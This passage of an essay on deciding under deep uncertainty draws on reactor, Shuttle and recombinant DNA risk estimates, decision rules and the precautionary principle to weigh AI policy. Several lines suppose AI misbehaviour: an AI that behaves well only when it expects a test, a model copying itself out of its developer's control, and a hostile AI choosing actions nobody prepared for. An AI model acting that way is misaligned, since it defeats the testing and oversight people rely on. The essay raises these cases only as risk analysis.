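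In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but criticised its numbers. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but believed their error bounds were "greatly understated". It cited, among other reasons, scarce data, poor statistical methods and the difficulty of calculating common-cause failures. In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

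Two months later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, so people nearby received small doses. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk while regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. The diagrams were therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for calculating the total risk.

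US commercial reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident. The chance of at least one core melt by then was about 2% at the estimated rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, and about 33% at a rate of one in 1,000. The accident was therefore about 16 times as likely at the higher rate, which counts against the estimate, though someone who chooses a rate after seeing the accident can always find one that fits well.

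Later experience also suggests that the estimate was too low. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five had suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one damaged reactor per 2,900 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, partly because Chernobyl's design was very different from that of the two American plants Rasmussen's team analysed. The three Fukushima reactors also failed after the same earthquake and tsunami, another case of common-cause failure, and counting them as one accident lowers the rate to about one per 4,800 reactor-years.

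Reactor risk analysis matured considerably after 1979. Analysts kept the basic diagrams but improved the theory by adding mechanisms, checking it against small failures and widening the error bounds. On the recommendation of Lewis's group, the regulator began to study minor incidents systematically. For each one, its analysts calculate how likely core damage would have been, given what had already failed. The industry set up an institute to share lessons between plants. From 1988 the regulator asked every plant to look for its own weaknesses instead of relying on results from two others. Its study of five plants, published in 1990, used panels of experts to describe uncertainty much more fully.

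### The Space Shuttle

NASA, the US space agency, first flew the Space Shuttle in 1981. Nobody had flown a reusable spacecraft like it, but engineers had a record of its most worrying component, the solid-fuel rocket, from thousands of earlier flights. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, reported the figures in an appendix to its findings. About 2,900 flights had produced 121 failures, or roughly one in 25. A safety officer thought one in 50 was more reasonable if early mistakes were left out, and that great care might bring the rate below one in 100.

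Feynman found that engineers mostly put the chance of losing a Shuttle near one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The managers also drew confidence from earlier successes. On some flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case it had burned a third of the way through, and managers described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings weren't designed to erode, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. Teller's group had calculated their safety factor from physical laws and pessimistic assumptions, while the Shuttle managers based theirs on flights that had succeeded despite a fault they didn't understand.

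NASA decided to carry crews routinely, including a schoolteacher, on the space shuttle, which had no means of escape during launch. The night before *Challenger*'s last flight, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold because the rubber rings in the booster joints might not seal. Their managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke up on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died.

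*Columbia* was lost in 2003, and another seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had again come to accept the problem.

The Shuttle program lost two orbiters in 135 flights, or about one every 68 flights. If the true risk per flight had been one in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million, compared with 39% if the risk had been one in 100.

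NASA analysts later estimated that the first flights had carried a risk of about one in ten, and the last ones about one in 90. The first 24 flights all returned safely before *Challenger* was lost on the 25th. At a risk of one in ten per flight, the chance of 24 safe returns would have been 8%, so NASA may have been lucky, or the later estimate may be somewhat too high. Either way, 24 safe flights could not have justified a figure of one in 100,000, because a run that long is quite likely (79%) even at a risk of one in 100.

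### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another, and grow the result in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected that the altered bacteria might escape and spread. No one had seen such an experiment cause disease, but there was little evidence that it couldn't.

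In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, who had not calculated a probability of harm, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until the dangers had been assessed. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. Researchers generally complied.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They ranked experiments by how dangerous the work seemed and matched each rank with a level of containment. Low-risk work needed only ordinary good practice, while the most dangerous permitted work needed sealed laboratories with air locks. Researchers could add a biological barrier by using weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that some experiments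 should not take place yet. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into detailed rules in 1976, and some AI developers have since borrowed the idea of graded levels.

The rules were meant to change, and researchers soon had evidence about the risks. Specialists in infectious disease concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ by accident. In a direct test published in 1979, researchers gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The institutes relaxed the rules in several stages between 1979 and 1982. Laboratories have since carried out enormous numbers of recombinant DNA experiments, and no known epidemic has come from them.

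Scientists have since disagreed about whether the precautions were worthwhile. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake that wasted time and money. In 1978 the precautions forced a Harvard team trying to make human insulin to take its work to a high-containment laboratory in England. Berg, however, argued that the scientists' openness won public trust and let the research continue.

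Berg's claim is hard to test. Some of the public did oppose the research, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of it in 1976. But nobody knows whether the opposition would have been stronger without Asilomar, or whether the scientists' warnings had helped to create it. The harm to research seems to have been modest. The voluntary pause lasted about seven months, and the first genetically engineered human insulin went on sale in the United States within eight years of the meeting.

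### Which way did the errors go?

The cases contain six separate judgements, because Bravo's yield and its fallout went wrong for different reasons.

| Judgement | Direction of the error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Danger deliberately overstated, conclusion correct | Pessimistic assumptions in place of data |
| Bravo's yield | Understated by a factor of 2.5 | Omitted mechanism: tritium from lithium-7 |
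| Bravo's fallout | Understated | Omitted mechanism: early fallout from the stratosphere |
| Reactor core melts | Probably understated several times over | False confidence in error bounds, and some omitted common causes |
| Loss of a Shuttle (managers) | Understated by a factor of more than 1,000 | False confidence based on past success |
| Recombinant DNA | Overstated | Excess caution, judged in hindsight |

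Shuttle managers made the largest numerical error because they disregarded the record of earlier rockets, which gave a fairly accurate estimate of the Shuttle's risk. People judging a new technology should therefore check whether any part of it already has a record of failure. Such a record is less useful when the feared event depends on an ability that no earlier technology had.

Omitted mechanisms are harder to handle because nobody can put a probability on a cause they haven't thought of. Analysts found some of them in the reactor case by studying small failures. The physicists who worried about the atmosphere tried to cover every relevant reaction and gave each a generous upper limit. This worked because well-established laws restricted what could happen. Biologists in 1974 had no comparable laws for the behaviour of altered bacteria, so they limited exposure and ran experiments.

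Calling the response to recombinant DNA excessive also depends on evidence that the biologists didn't have when they chose it. The better criticism is that any restriction kept long after 1977 was harder to defend, because by then there were good reasons to think that the standard bacteria were safe.

### How much can the cases prove?

People understated a danger in three of the five cases, but that 60% is not a reliable estimate of how often people understate new dangers. Even if the five cases were a random sample of all such judgements, the true share could easily lie anywhere between 15% and 95%. They are also not a random sample, since people remember these cases because they ended in disaster, came close to one, or involved an unusual attempt to prevent one.

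False alarms are easier to forget, and Kunkle and Ristvet describe several from the same weapons programme that few people have heard of. Before the Ivy Mike test, scientists met in Chicago to discuss whether the explosion might cause an undersea landslide and a destructive wave. Others studied whether its dust might cool the planet. In 1953 a naval weather officer suggested that large explosions might start typhoons. None of these things happened, and a list that included every such worry would contain many more overstated dangers.

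However, the record also omits dangers that people were slow to notice. Nielsen lists asbestos, leaded petrol, the pesticide DDT and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, all meant to be helpful. Some such harms took decades to recognise, and others may still be unrecognised. Successful precautions can distort the record too. If containment had prevented an outbreak in 1976, we would probably see the same uneventful history and conclude that containment had been unnecessary.

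The most serious bias, which Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in the collider safety case, is that only survivors can look back. If five experiments were run on each of 1,000 inhabited planets, and each experiment had a 10% chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 590 planets would still have inhabitants. Every historian there would record five frightening experiments that turned out to be safe, just as they would if the experiments had been harmless. For the same reason, we learn much less from the air not igniting in 1945 than from the later measurements of nitrogen.

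People survive near misses and smaller disasters and can learn from them. Nielsen points to at least two occasions when one person's decision stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange, a danger that a simple count of nuclear wars since 1945 would miss. Bravo, Three Mile Island and the Shuttle show how capable people can leave out a mechanism or trust a number too much. But these cases don't show how often such mistakes cause extinction, so they can't provide a fallback probability for AI.

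## How can one choose when no probability can be trusted?

Neither history nor theory yet gives a trustworthy probability of catastrophe from AI, but people still have to decide what to do. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for such cases, and applying them all to one example is the easiest way to see where they conflict.

Suppose a society can proceed with a new technology at full speed, halt it, or adopt it in stages, using it on a small scale first and expanding only if no serious harm appears. The technology is either benign or dangerous, and nobody knows which. The invented payoffs below measure how much better or worse things turn out than they would without the technology, so halting always scores 0.

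| Option | Technology is benign | Technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1000 |
| Stage | 80 | −60 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

Staging gives up a fifth of the benefit if the technology is benign, and avoids 94% of the harm if it is dangerous.

### Expected value

Someone who has a probability can multiply each payoff by its probability and add the results. If p is the probability that the technology is dangerous, the expected values are:

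Proceed: 100(1 − p) − 1000p = 100 − 1100p

Stage: 80(1 − p) − 60p = 80 − 140p

Halt: 0

At p = 10%, proceeding is worth −10, staging 66 and halting 0. Proceeding is best when p is below about 2% (20/960), staging is best between about 2% and 57% (80/140), and halting is best above that.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known defence of this approach in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as though they had definite probabilities and were maximising expected value, with outcomes measured on a suitable scale.

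The main objection is that people may have no probability worth using. Someone who estimates the danger at 1% should proceed and someone who estimates it at 3% should stage, but nobody can tell which estimate is right for a disaster that has never happened. The choice depends just as much on the size of the loss. If extinction counts as −1,000,000 instead of −1,000, proceeding is best only when the probability is below about one in 50,000.

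However, the estimate can be much less precise between the two thresholds. Someone who puts the danger at 5% disagrees greatly with someone who puts it at 50%, but both should proceed in stages.

### Rules that use no probabilities

Abraham Wald, another statistician, developed the *maximin* rule in the 1940s. Someone who follows it chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst results here are −1000, −60 and 0, so that person would halt. Some writers treat the precautionary principle as a version of this rule.

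Maximin ignores how unlikely the worst result is. Someone following it would halt even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, and even if a benign technology were worth a million points instead of 100. The rule would make sense against an opponent who always picks the most harmful outcome, and Wald's theory treats nature as such an opponent. Nature usually isn't one, although a capable AI with hostile aims could be.

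In 1951, Savage proposed a less pessimistic alternative called *minimax regret*. Regret is the gap between the payoff a person gets and the best payoff they could have had if they had known the truth. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret.

| Option | Regret if benign | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Stage | 20 | 60 | 60 |
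| Halt | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Staging has the smallest maximum regret, so people who follow this rule stage. Unlike maximin, it counts the benefits lost by halting.

The main flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the others, even if the new option is rejected. Suppose someone proposes an emergency defence programme with a payoff of −50 if the technology is benign and 50 if it is dangerous, because the defences would also be useful against other threats. The programme raises the best payoff in the dangerous case from 0 to 50. The maximum regret then rises from 60 to 110 for staging, stays at 100 for halting, and is 150 for the new programme. People who follow minimax regret would therefore reject the programme but switch from staging to halting.

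An older suggestion, which economists associate with Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one. At 50% each, staging is worth 10, halting 0 and proceeding −450, so staging is narrowly best. But as with Alexander's 50% rule, the result depends on how people divide the possibilities. If they split "dangerous" into "dangerous through misuse" and "dangerous through loss of control", and give each of the three possibilities a third, the probability of danger rises to two thirds without any new evidence. Staging is then worth about −13, so halting becomes best.

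### A range of probabilities

People often know too little to give one probability but enough to rule some out. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule for this situation, *maxmin expected utility* ("utility" is the economists' word for a payoff on a suitable scale). A decision-maker starts with a set of probabilities they consider reasonable, works out each option's lowest expected value across the set, and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

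One such set is 1% to 25%, the middle half of AI researchers' answers in the AI Impacts survey. At 25%, the least favourable probability in the set, proceeding is worth −175, staging 45 and halting 0, so the rule leads to staging. The rule is the same as maximising expected value if the set contains only one probability, and the same as maximin if it contains every probability from 0 to 100%, in which case it leads to halting.

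Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule fits choices that many people make and that no single probability can explain. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard case in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they expect fewer than 30 black balls. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they expect more than 30. Someone who compares bets by the lowest possible number of winning balls would make both choices, because that number is 30 for red and 0 for black, and 60 for "black or yellow" and 30 for "red or yellow".

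It is hard to decide which probabilities belong in the set. In the technology example, only the highest probability affects the choice, so a person whose range is 1–60% makes the same choice as one whose range is 59–60%. Raising the top of the range from 55% to 60% changes the choice from staging to halting. People who could not defend a single probability now have to defend the boundary of a range, and including one extreme expert could determine the choice.

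### Does every choice imply a credence?

Bayesians, who hold that a rational person's degrees of belief behave like probabilities, think that these rules only hide the degrees of belief behind a choice. In the example, someone who proceeds acts as if the probability of danger were below 2%, and someone who halts acts as if it were above 57%. People who halt without believing that the danger is so likely should explain why. For instance, they may think that staging would turn out worse than the table shows.

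A rule proposed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz illustrates the Bayesian point. It gives some weight to each option's best result and the rest to its worst, with more weight on the best result if the decision-maker is more optimistic. In the example, every option does at least as well when the technology is benign as when it is dangerous, so a 90% weight on the best result has the same effect as a 90% probability that the technology is benign.

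Bayesians also argue that ignoring this costs people money. Suppose someone holds two bets on the same draw from Ellsberg's urn, one on black and one on "red or yellow". Exactly one will win, whatever colour is drawn. If the holder pays a dollar to swap black for red, and another dollar to swap "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", exactly one bet will still win, so they have paid two dollars for nothing. Defenders of Gilboa and Schmeidler can reply that a person who considers both bets together would see that one is already certain to win, and would refuse to pay. This reply works only for people who consider their decisions together, which governments and companies often fail to do.

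Even people who use maximin need some view of what is likely, because they have to exclude far-fetched possibilities, such as a dropped pencil destroying the world. The Bayesians are therefore right that judgements of likelihood always guide action, but this doesn't mean that anyone needs an exact figure. In the example, a person only has to judge whether the probability of danger is below 2%, above 57% or in between.

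### Which options and which possibilities are on the list?

All these results depend on the choices made in drawing up the table. For example, if staging were impossible, people who maximise expected value would proceed whenever the danger was below about 9% and halt otherwise, while those who follow minimax regret would halt regardless.

Adding possibilities can matter even more. Cowen argued that AI could help with other threats to humanity's survival. Suppose the list includes a future in which a benign technology would have prevented a terrible pandemic, so that halting scores −500 while proceeding and staging still score 100 and 80. The worst result of halting is now −500, compared with −60 for staging, so anyone following maximin would switch from halting to staging.

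Staging is less attractive if a dangerous technology can seem harmless on a small scale and reveal the danger only after people depend on it, as with an AI that behaves well whenever it expects a test. Staging then has a value of −1000, the same as proceeding, and people who follow minimax regret would halt. For people who maximize expected value, the best choice also depends on how often staging fails. If it fails in half of the cases in which the technology is dangerous, staging is best only when the probability of danger is between about 4% and 13%, instead of 2% and 57%. Two people who both put the probability of danger at 20% could disagree about whether to halt simply because they disagree about whether early stages would reveal the problem.

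Helgeson concludes that as uncertainty deepens, more of the difficulty lies in setting up the decision and less in choosing a decision rule. Most decision theory starts with a finished table of options, possible conditions and outcomes. Applied researchers spend much of their effort producing that table, sometimes by starting with a policy and working backwards to the conditions in which it would fail.

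One of Helgeson's examples is a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The researchers started with the reservoirs rather than a detailed climate forecast, and asked which combinations of temperature and rainfall would leave them unable to meet demand with 95% reliability. This divided all possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough", so climate scientists only had to judge the chance of each. But "too dry" doesn't distinguish a slight shortfall from a severe one, and "dangerous" in the technology example has the same defect if it covers both a costly accident and human extinction.

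Small changes in how researchers define a problem can also change the answer. Helgeson describes a study of four linked reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, whose managers want to generate electricity, supply farms with water and protect Hanoi from floods. Subtly different measures of success on these goals led to significantly different sets of best policies.

### Robust decision making

A *robust policy* does acceptably well across many plausible models, without necessarily being best under any one of them. Staging is robust in the original table, because it is never the best option and never a terrible one. Robert Lempert and others at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed a method for finding such policies, called robust decision making. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis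 backwards. Instead of predicting the future and choosing the best response, analysts begin with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. The steps are:

1. The people involved list their goals, the policies they could adopt, and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test each policy hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate failures from successes.
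4. Everyone compares the trade-offs and revises the policies to deal with the failures, and the analysts test them again.

In the technology example, suppose the goal is never to fall more than 90 points short of the best option. Staging fails only when the danger stays hidden, so someone proposes adding containment, which consists of barriers that limit the harm from dangers that tests miss. Containment lowers the score by a further 20 points if the technology is benign.

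| Option | Benign | Danger shows early | Danger stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Stage | 80 | −60 | −1000 |
| Stage with containment | 60 | −70 | −90 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staging with containment falls short by 40, 70 and 90 points, so it is the only option that stays within the limit of 90 in every column. Reaching this result required no estimate of how likely each column was. The result does depend on the limit, though, and halting would also pass if the limit were 100. It also depends on the assumption that containment works, so another round of tests should include cases in which it doesn't.

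Lempert and colleagues report an application in Southern California. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier, adopted a 25-year plan that did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and how well the agency would carry out the plan. In 120 of the cases, the total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate.

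The analysts found that costs were high only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain soaking into underground reserves dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Reviewing the plan every five years and correcting it if supply fell too far behind demand cut the number of high-cost cases to about 30. The agency also chose to recycle more water and store more from wet years, which reduced the number to 25. Further measures could have removed almost all the remaining high-cost cases, but they were harder to carry out.

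The fall from 120 failures to 25 does not mean that the probability of failure fell from 60% to 12.5%. Those percentages would be probabilities only if each of the 200 cases were equally likely, and analysts who had included more dry futures would have counted more failures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether the method's appeal comes partly from unstated assumptions like this about how likely each future is. They also question why anyone should settle for a policy that is good enough in many futures instead of looking for the best policy while giving weight to robustness.

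One reply is that robust decision making helps people find better options and notice weak assumptions, but they still need some rule for the final choice. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* distinguishes the method from any particular standard for judging policies. In its flood protection example, analysts could judge sea walls by regret or by the probability of flooding, and use the early results to think of new designs.

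A study of terrorism insurance shows how much one weak assumption can matter. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government guaranteed insurers against losses from very large terrorist attacks if they offered cover against attacks of all sizes. When Congress was deciding in 2007 whether to renew the law, two government agencies estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. They assumed that without the law, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues varied this payment from nothing to all of the uninsured losses, along with 16 other uncertain factors, and found that the law would save taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions. The agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other payment.

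The method succeeded here, but the case also shows how much it depends on which uncertainties are listed. The agencies erred by leaving one out, and a list of 17 could also be incomplete.

In a 2025 paper for RAND, Lempert argues that some transformation of society is now inevitable and is certain to surprise both experts and decision-makers. He thinks advice based on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions in such conditions. He wants experts to use several models, expect to learn, and work out robust policies with the public.

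### Can the method work for AI?

Water planners could test their policies because they had a reasonable model of how rain, storage and demand affect supply. No comparable model connects AI policies to catastrophe. Researchers could build a model and run it thousands of times, but the runs would only vary the numbers inside mechanisms someone had already thought of. The planners of the Castle Bravo test made a similar mistake when they added three safety margins to a fallout model that left out the main cause of the harm.

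So far, people have mostly adapted stress tests for written policies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that AI companies' safety policies have clear internal thresholds for stopping or adding safeguards, but poor plans for failures that spread between organisations. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's control but be unable to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation was. Or a cyberattack might disable safety systems in biological laboratories.

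Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would say in advance how they would respond to a set of emergency scenarios. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and the registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, much as analysts using robust decision making look for ways a plan could fail. The staff could find that two organisations each expect the other to act, and they wouldn't need to estimate how likely the emergency is.

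*Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) applies the idea to universities' published rules. It takes a familiar activity and examines how the rules would apply if AI first assisted the person doing it, then handled parts of it, and finally replaced the person. This can reveal missing rules or unclear responsibilities, but not whether an AI system is safe or whether staff would follow the rules.

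### Scenario writers and underwriters

Stress tests need scenarios, and the worst omission may be a disaster that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for imagining and quantifying more scenarios. One team writes detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes. A separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, then estimates how often each catastrophe would happen and how much damage it would do. An agency combines the estimates with data on real events, publishes the result and commissions another story.

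Part of this already happens under the terrorism insurance law that RAND studied. Officials give insurers a precise account of an imaginary attack and ask what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, and the account specifies the time, the wind and the area affected. Although no such attack has ever happened there, insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and injured workers' claims.

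Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Each new story moves an event from the last group into the middle one. For a given kind of catastrophe, the basic calculation is:

Expected yearly loss = expected number of events per year × average loss per event

If underwriters expect an event once in 1,000 years and a loss of $50 billion, the expected loss is $50 million a year. An analyst who looks only at past events would leave this loss out. Even if the analyst had a 20% chance of thinking of the scenario, they would underestimate the expected loss by $40 million a year on average.

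Separating the writers from the underwriters matters because a vivid story can make an event seem likelier than it is. The writers can imagine freely, and the underwriters can then conclude that a frightening story would almost never happen. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency. This depends on the underwriters being less anxious than the writers, and Carpenter and colleagues also work through a case in which the underwriters overestimate the danger.

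The probability is the hardest part to estimate. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly estimate what an attack would cost, which they can work out from the buildings and people in the area. They have no comparable data for estimating how often AI will cause a new kind of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor raised the same problem about forecasters, and experience in pricing fires or car accidents doesn't solve it. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these errors average out to zero. If all the underwriters make the same mistake, asking more of them will not correct it.

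Adding up the estimates also requires the stories to describe separate events. Adding the estimates from ten stories about one electricity failure would count the same danger ten times. Real disasters may trigger one another, but the basic model treats them as independent. Carpenter and colleagues think the model can be extended to handle this.

However many scenarios people write, they cannot tell how much danger they have failed to imagine. AI might increase that unimagined danger, because a system with hostile aims could deliberately choose actions people had not prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, though secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

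The process also leaves out the benefits of AI, so it cannot show whether to proceed, stage or halt. The process could help people fill in the "dangerous" column of the table, but they would still need the other column and a rule for choosing. Extinction is especially hard to price because nobody would be left to pay or collect on a claim. If underwriters treated it as an infinite loss, any extinction scenario with even a tiny chance of coming true would outweigh every possible benefit. Carpenter and colleagues warn against such a rule, and say that people who imagine the end of the world should also consider how humanity would respond.

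## When does precaution give usable advice?

In 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted a declaration on the environment with a simpler approach to deep uncertainty than the statisticians' rules. Under its Principle 15, governments must not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. This is one of the best-known statements of the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) reports that variations of the principle appear in at least fourteen international documents and that its many definitions are incompatible.

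### Weak and strong versions

The Rio version is weak because it only rules out one excuse for doing nothing. Governments still have to work out which measures are worth their cost. A strong version requires proof of safety before an activity can go ahead. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin and issued a statement that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The statement covers any threat to health or the environment, however small. Some campaigners go further and would stop a risky activity until scientists show that the damage will not occur.

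Sunstein calls the weak version a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until everyone was sure it was a problem. Steel, a philosopher of science, gives the weak version a larger role in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He treats it as a rule for choosing other rules. It says that people should avoid any decision method that uncertainty can paralyse, such as a cost-benefit analysis that cannot start without probabilities.

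The weak version does not settle how plausible a threat must be, which is often what people disagree about. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, describe the dispute over a California bill on the safety of advanced AI, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The Chamber of Progress complained that the bill would make developers write "speculative fiction" about threats with no basis in reality. People who think a danger is imaginary can accept Principle 15 and still oppose every measure against that danger.

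Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version because it makes companies research the risks of their products. If a product stays legal until someone proves it harmful, its maker has a reason not to look for harms. Makers would not have to prove safety with certainty, since regulators can set a standard of proof, as they do for medicines. But Carpenter (2024) found that a simple version of this licensing would suit the most advanced AI badly. The product is hard to define, nobody has trustworthy probabilities for the harms, and the risks may spread from one place to another. A drug company can test a fixed compound on volunteers, whereas users can connect an AI model to new tools after its release.

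### How the strong version can forbid everything

Sunstein's main objection is that the strong version gives no advice at all:

1. It forbids any step that might cause serious harm, unless someone shows that the step is safe.
2. Regulation might cause serious harm, by taking away benefits or pushing people towards other dangers.
3. Doing nothing might cause serious harm too.
4. So the strong version forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

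Strict testing of medicines keeps bad drugs off the market but delays good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead people to burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water can force local suppliers to close, and people may then dig private wells that contain even more arsenic. Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give advice only because people look at one risk at a time, dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and trust nature more than new technology.

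The same problem arises for AI. Continuing to develop it might lead to human extinction, but halting development might leave people without its help against a pandemic, and nobody can prove that either course is safe.

Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks an unusual version of the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the harms of regulating and of not regulating are seldom equal. Steel examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation, or only mild, reversible measures such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. The brief pause in recombinant DNA research was also mild and reversible. Nuclear power is a harder case, because the coal that may replace it also harms people.

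Others would apply the principle only to threats that meet a minimum standard of plausibility. Hopster mentions that one philosopher calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". It excludes far-fetched worries, but Steel points out that it does not remove the contradiction. If the harms of a precaution also meet the standard, the principle still recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it.

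### When should people plan for the worst?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006. Gardiner would use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst result, only when four conditions hold:

1. People cannot know the probabilities, or can know them only very insecurely.
2. They care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
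3. The other options could have unacceptable results.
4. The feared results are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. For AI, the first condition clearly holds, and the third holds for anyone who finds a risk of extinction unacceptable. Whether the fourth holds depends on how much people trust the untested account of how AI misbehaviour would lead to catastrophe.

The second condition is the main obstacle. One defense of it is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. That may justify giving up extra wealth, but it is less convincing if AI could also save lives or prevent other catastrophes. Halting must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, which it would not do if another disaster were likely without AI.

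Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, many rules recommend it, so the principle adds little. It also gives no guidance when the precaution requires a large sacrifice or might fail, which is when people most need advice.

### Steel's test, applied to a moratorium

Steel's own repair starts from a template: if a threat is bad enough, and the evidence for it is good enough, people should take a certain precaution. Specifying how bad the threat must be, how good the evidence must be, and which precaution to take produces a particular version of the principle. The precaution must then meet two requirements, which Steel together calls proportionality. *Consistency* means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the less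 costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

To fill in the blanks, people first set a safety target and count missing it as the harm. They then choose the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. There is a plausible mechanism by which unrestricted greenhouse gas emissions could severely harm many millions of people. By the estimates Steel uses, an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by 1–3.5% by 2050, which Steel does not regard as a catastrophe. The same version of the precautionary principle can therefore rule out unrestricted emissions and permit the tax.

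Three possible versions show how the test might work for AI, assuming that the mechanism by which AI could cause extinction counts as plausible.

| Version of the principle | Unrestricted development | Permanent moratorium | Two-year moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Restrict anything with a plausible way of killing millions | Ruled out | Ruled out | Disputed |
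| Restrict anything with a plausible way of causing extinction | Ruled out | Disputed | Probably allowed |

The first version fails the consistency test, because someone can always imagine a disaster that more advanced AI would have prevented. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that a global moratorium has its own risk, because it would make long-term stagnation more likely.

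The second version may also fail. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI would soon have prevented 5% of those deaths, a two-year delay would result in about 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. It is uncertain whether AI would save so many people so quickly, but the principle is supposed to apply to uncertain harms. According to a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel never says clearly what makes an outcome catastrophic. The verdict on the delay depends on that definition.

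A two-year moratorium does best under the third version. It could still fail if it moved development to secret projects that took fewer precautions. A permanent moratorium is harder to defend, because it would leave humanity without AI's help against every later threat.

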